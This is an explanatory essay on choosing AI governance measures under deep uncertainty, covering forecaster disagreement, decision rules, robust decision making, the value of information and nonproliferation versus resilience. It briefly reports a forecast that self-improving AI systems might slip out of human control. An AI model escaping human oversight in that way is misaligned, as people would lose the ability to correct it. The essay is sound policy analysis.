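# Choosing AI governance measures that hold up across different futures, and when to gather information first

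## The choice and the ways of making it

AI governance is the set of laws, public programmes and company rules that shape how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on guesses about the future. Experts disagree about what AI will become, and a rule that protects the public in one future can waste money or do harm in another. Some rules are hard to repeal, and some technologies are impossible to recall once they spread. Planners in defence, water supply and climate policy have faced similar problems and have developed methods for comparing policies when nobody can say how likely each future is.

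Suppose a government expects AI companies to release much more powerful systems over the next few years, and must decide how to respond before it knows whether they will be dangerous. It could require a licence before any company trains or releases one. It could leave the companies alone and spend money on defences, such as securing the software that runs hospitals and power grids and watching for new diseases. Or it could do nothing. If the systems prove harmless, licensing will have delayed useful products and shut out small firms for no gain. If they prove dangerous, doing nothing will have left citizens exposed.

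### The technology and the measures on offer

An AI model is a program that learns from data. During training, computers adjust its numerical parameters, called weights, until it performs well on that data. Training and running a large model take compute, meaning chips and processing time. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They can write software, analyse scientific papers and, as agents, carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copy and modify. Developers can't undo that release, because nobody can recall the copies.

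Officials learn what a model can do largely from capability evaluations, which test its performance on tasks, including dangerous ones. These tests can overstate or understate the danger. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone do harmful work in a laboratory. A low score can hide a danger that appears only when a user connects the model to other tools. A model may also solve a hard coding problem once and then fail on a similar one.

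The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sorts the available measures into five families, all of which rely on government expertise. Governments can test models and watch for early signs of danger. They can control compute, model weights and access to models. They can set rules for using AI in settings where mistakes could do serious harm, such as military command. They can help defenders get more from AI than attackers do, and they can prepare for emergencies that prevention fails to stop. Licensing is a form of nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can build, hold or use powerful AI. Spending on defences builds resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm, limit it and recover. Testing mostly provides knowledge, and the value of that knowledge depends on whether it could change the decision.

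### Where AI may be heading

The Federation of American Scientists divides views about AI's course roughly into three camps, though many people hold a mixture. One camp, the sceptics, thinks companies and investors have oversold a limited technology, and worries about fraud, wasted capital and public bodies buying systems that do not work.

Others see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who gave this view its name, compare AI with steam power and electricity. Electricity raised productivity only after owners reorganised their factories around it. On this view, the effects of AI arrive over decades and people stay in charge, while the dangers come from brittle systems, misplaced trust and the spread of harmful skills to more people.

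The remaining camp expects AI to become an actor in its own right, possibly within years. Its members often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at intellectual work, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a strong version of this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicting that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, with AI systems doing the research that produces more capable ones. People might then lose control of these systems.

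Members of the last two camps, including Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) to work out where they disagree. They agree that AI will behave much like other technologies until "strong AGI" arrives, by which they mean systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. They also agree that the normal-technology view would have failed if such systems came within a decade. They disagree about what limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long feedback from real-world use, which would slow progress. The AI 2027 camp thinks AI that can automate AI research would remove most of the delay.

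Many specialists hold views somewhere in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how important a panel of experts expected AI to be by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's and 11% to one comparable with the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for something smaller. The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a demanding definition that covers every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A licensing law written in 2026 might therefore be needed soon afterwards or not for decades.

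The camps agree on some policies. Lifland and colleagues jointly support disclosure by developers, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These proposals could be called "no-regret measures", which are said to help whichever future arrives. Their list doesn't include licensing, so the government still faces the harder part of its decision.

### Why there are no agreed probabilities

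Forecasters disagree too widely about how likely the dangerous future is for their estimates to settle the choice. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and concerned forecasters put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

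Individual forecasters also change their estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median date of 2028 for strong AGI in April 2025, and by that November it was 2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his forecast for a nearer milestone then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in about three months. That milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Careful forecasters should revise their estimates, but a legislature cannot rewrite its statutes every quarter to match.

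Lohn attributes the problem to the difference between randomness and ignorance. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But any of the three faces you haven't seen could also have a star, so the true probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. That range reflects your ignorance, and a single probability doesn't show it. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 0.25 probability of catastrophe may have strong evidence for that figure. Another may have almost no evidence either way (Lohn's figures are 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance) and give the same 0.25. A minister should treat these two forecasts differently.

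Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that such numbers are not justified well enough to base policy on. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that for frontier AI nobody can even list all the events that would need probabilities. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, by contrast, defends probabilities for unique events as a way to communicate expectations precisely and hold forecasters to account. That is a fair defence of forecasting, but a government would still need a way to decide whose forecast to use.

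Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on the causal model that links actions to results, or on the value of the outcomes. This differs from ordinary risk, such as a fair lottery, where everyone knows the odds. Deep uncertainty also comes in degrees. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a scale that runs from statistical uncertainty, through cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, to cases where people do not know what they are missing. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) places AI regulation under deep uncertainty because AI systems change quickly, show unexpected properties and interact with their surroundings through feedback.

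### Four rules applied to one table

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. The table below applies them to the licensing decision with invented scores. A score of zero represents a harmless future in which the government did nothing, and negative scores are losses. Licensing loses more in the harmless future because the products it holds back there would have done only good. Regret is the difference between a measure's score in a given future and the best measure's score in that future.

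| Measure | Harmless future | Dangerous future | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict (licensing) | −40 | −20 | −40 | 40 |
| Resilience (defences) | −5 | −50 | −50 | 30 |
| Nothing | 0 | −100 | −100 | 80 |

The standard rule is to choose the measure with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its scores in each future, weighted by the probability of that future. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected value is −40 + 20*p* for licensing, −5 − 45*p* for resilience and −100*p* for doing nothing. Resilience overtakes doing nothing when *p* passes 1/11, or about 0.09, and licensing overtakes resilience when *p* passes 7/13, or about 0.54. Under this rule, the government should build defences when *p* is between those values.

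Maximin ignores probabilities. The government chooses the measure whose worst score is best. Licensing can lose at most 40 points, compared with 50 for resilience and 100 for doing nothing, so the government chooses licensing.

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities, but it is based on each measure's regret, which is how far the measure falls short of the best one available in the same future. Doing nothing is best in the harmless future, where licensing has a regret of 40 and resilience a regret of 5. Licensing is best in the dangerous future, where resilience has a regret of 30 and doing nothing a regret of 80. The government chooses the measure whose largest regret is smallest, so it builds defences, with a largest regret of 30 compared with 40 for licensing and 80 for doing nothing.

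Under satisficing, the government sets a standard for "good enough" and prefers the measure that meets it across the widest range of futures, even if some other measure is best in each of them. With only two futures, the result depends almost entirely on where the standard is set. If the government tolerates any loss up to 50, both licensing and resilience meet the standard, but if the limit is 45, only licensing does.

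The rule is more informative when we check it against more cases. For example, we can treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as a separate opinion about the danger. Licensing has the highest expected value over 46% of that range, resilience over 45% and doing nothing over 9%. But resilience comes within 15 points of the best measure over 77% of the range, compared with 69% for licensing and 36% for doing nothing.

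Mogensen and Thorstad liken the first count to plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite, and the second to approval voting, where each voter backs every acceptable candidate. Their argument for approval voting is that it mostly avoids splitting votes between similar options. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want the tax alone. If there are two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax alone would win a plurality vote with 40%. Under approval voting, people who like one version would usually back the other too.

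### What is wrong with each rule

Under maximin, the worst case on the list decides the choice, however unlikely it is. Suppose a third future is added in which licensing at home hands the lead in AI to a hostile state, with scores of −150 for licensing, −60 for resilience and −70 for doing nothing. The government now chooses resilience, even if everyone involved thinks the new future has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. People who disagree about policy therefore end up arguing about which futures to include.

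A milder version of maximin uses a range of probabilities and chooses the measure whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. With Lohn's two figures, 0.001 and 0.25, as the ends of the range, resilience has a lowest expected value of −16.25, compared with −25 for doing nothing and almost −40 for licensing. Lohn's figures are for existential catastrophe, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules of this type still give extreme opinions too much weight. Two policies may do about equally well at the extremes while one does much better everywhere in between, and that advantage does not affect the rule's ranking.

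Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice even if that option is rejected. Suppose a minister proposes a complete halt to training, which scores −90 in the harmless future and −5 in the dangerous one. The government rejects it because its largest regret is 90. But the proposal raises the best available score in the dangerous future from −20 to −5, which increases the largest regret of resilience from 30 to 45. The largest regret of licensing stays at 40, so the government switches from resilience to licensing, an effect that anyone who drafts the list of options can exploit.

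Expected value has the opposite weakness, since it needs a probability that may have no basis. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, accepts this difficulty for climate change and advises planners to "do your best with probabilities and values". But a plan that is best on the planner's guess may be very bad on other guesses that the evidence allows. For example, doing nothing beats resilience by a little over 2 points at *p* = 0.05, but loses by 11.5 points if the right figure is 0.3.

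One objection to avoiding probabilities altogether is that any choice implies some probability. A government that accepts the table's scores and chooses licensing to get the best average result is acting as if the chance of danger is above 0.54. Satisficing may not avoid this either, because saying that a measure does acceptably in "most" futures means counting futures, and counting them equally treats them as equally likely. The sweep across values of *p* weighted every value equally, and their average is 0.5, a higher chance of danger than even Lohn's concerned group reported for its own question.

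Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence. They argue that if the evidence supports only a set of probabilities, none of which is the correct one, then a measure of how much of the set favours a policy is not itself a probability. They doubt that this will persuade everyone, and they find the charge harder to answer when analysts count futures directly, because exactly one of those futures will come true.

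The reply seems right, but it is a weaker objection than it might appear, because people need not agree on *p*. The table shows that they need only agree whether it lies below 0.09, above 0.54 or in between, so someone who says 0.15 can support the same measure as someone who says 0.5. Uncertainty about the scores is the more serious problem. If defences work badly, so that the loss in the dangerous future is 90 points with them instead of 50, there is no probability at which resilience is strictly the best choice, and minimax regret also favours licensing. A useful method therefore has to vary the scores as well as the probabilities.

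### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed such a method around 2000, called robust decision making. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) presents its aim as to improve decisions rather than predictions. In this literature, a measure is robust if it performs acceptably in every future taken seriously, even if it isn't the best option in any of them.

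Decision-makers and analysts first write down the strategies they are considering, their goals, the facts they are unsure of and a computer model that links all of these. The analysts then run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. Search algorithms find the few conditions that best separate failures from successes, such as "this plan fails when costs fall slowly and damages are high". The group then revises the strategies, often by adding a trigger, which is an observable event or test result, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated response. They run the revised strategies through the same analysis. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood protection, where a first round of analysis might suggest new arrangements of walls that nobody had considered.

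In an early study published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert used this method to examine whether governments should cut greenhouse gases with a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both or neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, and a search program picked out 1,611 plausible futures that differed as widely as possible while still matching economic history since 1950. They measured each policy's regret in each future and found the five inputs that mattered most. The tax alone did best where climate damage was low and new technology spread easily. The combination did best in almost all other futures. When it wasn't the best policy it was only slightly worse, whereas the tax alone could be much worse than the best. Finally, they searched the remaining inputs for counter-examples and found none.

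The study identified what governments would have to believe to prefer the tax alone, which narrowed their original dispute, but it did not establish which world they were in. Whether the method leads to better decisions over the long run is unknown because, as Mogensen and Thorstad observe, the policies play out over decades and the tools are too new to have a track record.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this kind for AI policy, though several papers call for one. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for applying methods for deep uncertainty to the field, and *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes software that would generate thousands of scenarios for research groups to share. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making by name. He complains that AI companies' safety policies contain triggers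 for their own conduct but little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. He proposes a public registry where each of them would file advance plans for what it would do in given scenarios. The registry would expose gaps between the plans but would not simulate how they perform.

The closest example to a completed exercise relies on expert opinion. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a structured survey designed to bring out disagreement, to study the future of European AI rules. The experts strongly favoured citizen participation and international governance but rated both as improbable. This finding would matter for any simulation, because a strategy that performs well across many futures is of little use if no government is likely to carry it out.

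AI governance lacks a model for this kind of analysis. Robalino and Lempert could discard any set of assumptions that failed to reproduce fifty years of growth and energy use. An analyst of AI licensing would have to assume how quickly other developers catch up with the frontier, how many of them evade the law and how much harm good defences prevent. Only a few years of relevant history would be available to check those assumptions. Even so, an analyst could use a crude model to find which of them would reverse the choice between licensing and defences.

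## What it is worth to learn before committing

A government that can't agree on how likely the dangerous future is may still find out more before it decides. It could pay for better tests of AI models, wait to see what the next models can do, or make companies hand over records they now keep private. These options take money or time, so the government needs to know how much the answers would be worth. The value of information is how much better decision-makers can expect to do by learning a fact before they choose instead of afterwards.

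### What a perfect forecast would be worth

Suppose officials put the probability of danger at 0.3. With the invented scores, the expected value is 0.7 × −40 + 0.3 × −20 = −34 for licensing, 0.7 × −5 + 0.3 × −50 = −18.5 for defences, and −30 for doing nothing. Defences score highest, so the government should build them.

Now suppose someone could tell the government for certain which future was coming. If the answer was "harmless", it would do nothing and score 0. If the answer was "dangerous", it would choose licensing and score −20. Before hearing the answer, it can therefore expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × −20 = −6. That is 12.5 points better than −18.5, so 12.5 points is the most the government should pay for the answer. In general, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

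EVPI = E[maxₐ *u*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score of measure *a* in future *s*, and E is the expected value over the possible futures. To the left of the minus sign, the government learns the future and then picks the best measure for it. To the right, it has to pick a measure first.

Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out much of the mathematics for business decisions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They also showed how to reach the same number through regret, which they called opportunity loss. Defences have a regret of 5 in the harmless future and 30 in the dangerous one, so their expected regret is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 12.5. No experiment can be worth more than the expected regret of the best choice available without it, so this figure is an upper limit on the research budget.

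The maximum value of research depends on the probability of danger. It is 0.8 points if that probability is 0.01, rises to about 18.5 points at 0.54, where licensing and defences tie, and falls to 2 points at 0.95. People who are already confident either way have little to gain from research.

Uncertainty about a fact is a poor guide to the value of learning it. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), demonstrates this with a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rivals' bid would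 add 27/96. The rivals' bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost but 27 times as valuable to know, because the company can use it to control whether it wins. Learning both facts would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

The same effect appears in the licensing example. Suppose defences are equally likely to leave a loss of 10 or 90 points in the dangerous future. Learning which is true adds only 0.25 points by itself, because if defences work poorly, the government would switch to doing nothing, which is barely better. Learning both how well defences work and whether the danger is real would be worth 14 points, while the values of learning each separately add up to only 12.75. Research on defences is therefore worth more to a government that is also investing in tests of the danger.

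### What an imperfect test would be worth

No real test gives certainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a capability evaluation raises an alarm 90% of the time when the future is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is harmless. With a 0.3 probability of danger, the chance of an alarm is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. An alarm raises the probability of danger to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, and a clean result lowers it to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05.

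These two probabilities fall on either side of the range from 0.09 to 0.54 in which defences are best, so the government should choose licensing after an alarm and do nothing after a clean result. Licensing after an alarm contributes 0.14 × −40 + 0.27 × −20 = −11 to the expected score. Doing nothing after a clean result contributes 0.03 × −100 = −3, from the rare cases in which the test misses a real danger. The total is −14, so the test is worth 4.5 points, a little over a third of the value of perfect information. The general formula is

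Value of a test = E[maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *z*]] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where *z* is the test result. Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate it by imagining every possible result, finding the best choice after each one, and averaging.

A result adds value only when it changes the choice. Suppose a weaker test catches half of real dangers and has the same rate of false alarms. An alarm would raise the probability of danger from 0.3 to 0.52, and a clean result would lower it to 0.21. Those are large shifts, but defences are the best measure at both probabilities, so the test is worth nothing. Howard observes that a source may be unreliable through "incompetence or mendacity". A developer that runs its own tests could avoid licensing by weakening them just enough that an alarm no longer justified a licence, even if they remained informative.

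A good test can also help people who disagree about the odds. With the 90% test, anyone who starts with a probability of danger between about 0.21 and 0.90 should prefer licensing after an alarm and reject it after a clean result. They can agree in advance to adopt licensing only after an alarm, without agreeing on the probability. The test won't change the choice of people outside that range. Someone who starts at 0.1 would still prefer defences after an alarm, and someone who starts at 0.95 would still want licensing after a clean result. The range also depends on the test's error rates, which people who distrust each other may dispute too.

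These calculations treat each lost point as equally bad, whether it is part of a small loss or a large one. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* warns that the expected gain in utility can be a poor measure of what information is worth when the decision-maker's attitude to risk matters. With defences alone, the government never loses more than 50 points, but doing nothing after a clean test result leaves a 3% chance of losing 100. A government that especially wants to avoid that loss might keep its defences even after a clean result and accept a smaller average gain from the test.

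### Keeping the better choice available

The discussion so far assumes that the test result arrives before the government has to choose. Often it arrives later, when some options may be gone. Economists first studied this problem by asking when to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefits of an activity, which is a reason to restrict it somewhat. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both considered cases where a developer can build later but can't restore the land after building, and where people will learn more over time about the value of leaving it wild.

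For example, suppose a dam is worth 60 points if a government builds it now and 55 if it waits a year. The valley, left wild, is equally likely to be worth 20 or 90, so its average value is 55. If the government will learn nothing more about the valley during the year, it should build now, because waiting loses 5 points. If it will learn the valley's true value, it can wait, then build if the value is 20 and preserve the valley if it is 90. That plan is worth an average of 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 90 = 72.5 points, 12.5 more than building now.

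Option value is the value of keeping a later choice open while information arrives. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book applied the idea to companies. A firm that sinks money into a factory gives up the chance to wait for better information, so it should usually require more than a bare expected profit before investing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how this relates to the earlier work on land. The two definitions of option value do not always give the same number. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, says that option value is distinct from the value of information but bounded by it.

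Under these definitions, information has value only if it can change the decision while the better choice is still available. Similarly, the cost-benefit guidance of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that uncertainty and irreversibility justify changing the usual decision rule only when there is also an opportunity to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites earlier management research that counts a postponed decision as an option only if the firm has a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision to make then. By that standard, a government does not have an option on licensing if its legislature would block licensing whatever a test found.

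Arrow and Fisher also assumed that people would learn more about the land over time, whether or not anyone built on it, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*. Some facts about AI emerge only when people use it, which weakens the case for simply waiting.

### Waiting for the test, or restricting until it is done

If the evaluation takes a year, the government could build defences now and introduce licensing only if the test indicates danger. But during that year companies may release more models and harmful skills may spread, so late licensing will prevent less harm than licensing today. This extra harm, *L*, occurs only when the future is dangerous and the government restricts late, so it can't be subtracted as a fixed amount for running the test.

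The government could also restrict at once, under a law that lapses if the test finds no danger, and build defences in the meantime. Suppose that in the harmless future, the loss is 10 points when the restriction lapses, 5 for the defences and 5 for the delayed products. If the test misses a real danger, the restriction lapses and the country has to rely on its defences, with a loss of 50 points. For simplicity, the scores for licensing after an alarm leave out what the government has already spent on defences.

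| What happens | Probability | Defences, no test | Defences, then licensing on an alarm | Restriction that lapses if the test is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, clean result | 0.56 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Harmless, false alarm | 0.14 | −5 | −40 | −40 |
| Dangerous, alarm | 0.27 | −50 | −20 − *L* | −20 |
| Dangerous, missed by the test | 0.03 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Expected value | | −18.5 | −15.3 − 0.27*L* | −18.1 |

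For the government that waits, the four cases contribute −2.8, −5.6, −5.4 − 0.27*L* and −1.5, which add up to −15.3 − 0.27*L*. If delay does no harm, waiting for the test is 3.2 points better than relying on defences without the test. The gain is smaller than the 4.5 points calculated earlier because the government has now built defences it would have skipped after a clean result.

The gain disappears when 0.27*L* reaches 3.2, at an *L* of about 11.9. Late licensing would still help at that point if the danger were real, since a loss of 31.9 is better than a loss of 50. But the government can't tell a true alarm from a false one, and the benefit no longer outweighs the loss from licensing after false alarms. A government that heard the alarm should keep its defences and do nothing more. The test is as accurate as before, but it is now worthless because late licensing helps too little to justify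 acting on an alarm.

The temporary restriction avoids this delay. Its four cases contribute −5.6, −5.6, −5.4 and −1.5, for a total of −18.1. The restriction beats waiting when 0.27*L* is more than 2.8, or when *L* is above about 10.4. But it is only 0.4 points better than building defences and never running the test, so small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. For instance, the advantage disappears if the total loss in the harmless future is 10.8 instead of 10.

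The calculation also assumes that the restriction lapses after a clean result. If it stays in force, it becomes full licensing, which makes the outcome another 30 points worse in the harmless future and 30 points better in the rare dangerous future that the test missed. The expected net loss is 0.56 × 30 − 0.03 × 30 = 15.9 points, so a 2.5% chance that the restriction stays in force after a clean result is enough to cancel its 0.4-point advantage.

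The temporary restriction looks much better the more likely one thinks danger is. If the probability of danger is 0.5, the restriction scores −19.5, compared with −27.5 for defences without a test. It then beats waiting once *L* passes about 4.4, and it would still beat untested defences if it had a 75% chance of never lapsing. If the probability is 0.1, it scores −16.7, compared with −9.5 for defences, and is clearly a bad idea. So people who agree on how to respond to the test result may still disagree about what a government should do while the test is running, because they disagree about how likely danger is.

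### Two things that are hard to undo

The example contains two kinds of irreversibility. A capability that has spread cannot be recalled, which is why *L* can be large. A regime can also be hard to dismantle, because agencies hire staff, firms set up compliance departments, and licensed companies come to value the barrier to rivals. An argument that counts only one of these will always seem to favour either regulating early or waiting, depending on which it leaves out.

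Environmental economists have faced the same two problems. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, because some equipment has only one use. Fishing fleets are a common example. In climate policy, a country may have to live with the gas it has released if it cuts emissions too slowly, or scrap power stations it could have kept if it cuts them too quickly.

Many governments have accepted a precautionary principle for such cases. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether economic theory supports the principle, and in particular whether a society that expects to learn more about a risk should act sooner than one that expects to learn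 nothing.

In one model, people consume a good over two periods, and the good may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on their total consumption, allowing for some natural decay. Two societies start with the same beliefs about the risk, but only one expects research results before the second period. That society has a reason to delay cutting consumption, because it will later know better how much to cut. But it also has a reason to cut now. It will adjust its later consumption to the research results and take on more risk after good news, which makes its future more uncertain as seen from today.

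Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much people dislike risk, where *v* is their utility from consumption. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that expecting better information justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a standard family of utility functions, this means that relative risk aversion must be below 1. Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, so we cannot tell from the theory whether a society should act first or learn first.

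Irreversible damage strengthens the case for acting early. In one simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When people could not undo their earlier consumption, it fell to less than 2. But Gollier and colleagues also discuss the economist Charles Kolstad's work on irreversible investment in pollution control. A society that invests and then learns that the damage is small cannot instantly get rid of the equipment. When Kolstad assumed that controls could never be relaxed, precaution was no longer the best policy in his model.

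A government therefore can't decide whether to restrict AI on the basis of irreversibility alone. The spread of model weights is harder to undo than a licensing law, because a legislature can repeal the law, though slowly and with some effort, while nobody can recall copied weights. But the permanent spread of a harmless capability does no damage, whereas a licensing law that is never repealed imposes a burden every year. The choice depends on how likely each mistake is, how much harm it would do, and how long it would last.

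The historian of science David Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that people can change a technology easily while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is too deeply built into the economy and society to change easily. This timing problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma. He recommended making decisions that people can reverse, correct and adapt, rather than trying to forecast better.

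The dilemma isn't always so severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as emitting a known pollutant. They have also done well with nuclear power and aviation, where a few expert organisations run the systems and build in several layers of protection. But this record includes many cases where controls arrived late and then caught up, as with car exhausts. Parson points out that catching up works only if the damage does not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime.

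He expects more trouble from technologies that have many uses and no clear boundaries, including AI. Their risks depend on how people decide to use them, so regulators may discover the danger late and then regulate the wrong thing. He argues that if regulators have to act before they understand the risk, they must choose controls they can tighten or loosen as they learn. Tewari reaches a similar result for companies. The more of AI's future progress a company can incorporate into a system it installs today, the stronger the case for installing it now. Above a certain level, installing it now is better than either waiting or running a pilot. For the same reason, a licensing law with thresholds that regulators can revise might be worth adopting early.

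Scientists have used a temporary restriction before. In the 1970s, some biologists feared that organisms made with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, might escape and cause a catastrophe. Researchers paused the work while experts assessed the risk, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules. Parson counts this as a success but admits that the experts knew so little that humanity may simply have been lucky. The pause was also easier to arrange than one on commercial AI would be, because public agencies funded much of the research and the scientists were a small group who knew each other.

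### Who gains from delay

A critic could object that this treats waiting as neutral, when some people profit from it. While officials study AI products, companies can go on selling them and gain customers, money and political allies, which they can then use to dispute the results or ask for another study. Parson says this happened with climate change, and he blames much of the supposed scientific controversy on interests that opposed controls. He also cites work by Donald Ludwig and colleagues on fisheries. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure pushes up the official estimate, and the fleet catches too many.

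The objection has force, and we can use the example to estimate how much. Suppose lobbying sometimes stops the government from acting on an alarm. If *L* is 5, waiting for the test is worth 1.85 points more than defences alone when the government always acts, and that advantage halves when it acts half the time. Waiting falls behind the temporary restriction only if the chance of acting drops below about 22%. Pressure to weaken the test does more damage. If the test's detection rate falls from 90% to 54% and its false alarm rate stays the same, the test is worth nothing even when delay does no harm.

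But delay can also benefit people who want restrictions. An established company with a licence would welcome an extension of a temporary rule, and the agency that enforces it might too. In the example with a 0.3 probability of danger, this pressure to extend the rule is the greater concern, because a 2.5% chance of the rule becoming permanent was enough to make adopting it a mistake. With a 0.5 probability, lobbying by developers would be the greater concern. The objection is a reason to look at who controls the delay, but it doesn't by itself favour restricting first.

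Gollier and colleagues suggest that a precautionary principle might help guard against opportunistic decision-makers whom the public can't easily monitor. It would remove one excuse for doing nothing. But a rule that gives regulators more power creates a similar problem, and Parson accepts that his own proposals would move decisions from elected bodies to technical experts.

The rule for what happens if a test is never finished can give either side a reason to obstruct it. Supporters of a restriction gain by dragging out the test if the restriction lapses only after a clean result. If it instead lapses on a fixed date unless evaluators have raised an alarm, developers gain by withholding the access that evaluators need. A government could reduce both incentives by giving the test to a body that neither side controls, setting a deadline, and extending the restriction only for a developer that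 refuses access.

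## Nonproliferation and resilience as rival strategies

The government in the licensing example had two serious options, to restrict AI or to build defences against it. Two works from spring 2025 defend real versions of these options. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that governments should reject nonproliferation and invest in resilience. The two strategies are based on different forecasts, so a government that can't tell which future is coming needs to know how each strategy would perform if its forecast were wrong.

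### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has civilian uses but can also kill large numbers of people. They expect great powers to deter each other from racing to build an AI strong enough to dominate the rest, because rivals would sabotage any such project, probably by hacking it and in the extreme by bombing its data centres.

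Terrorists are harder to deter, so the nonproliferation part of the strategy is meant to limit what they can do. It has three layers, each addressing a different way of obtaining dangerous AI.

To prevent groups from building or running powerful models on their own machines, Hendrycks and colleagues would track advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm that old ones had been destroyed. A chip can also estimate its position by timing signals from several known places. The estimate is accurate enough to identify the country, and the chip could shut down if someone moved it without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some smuggling to continue and want these features to reduce it.

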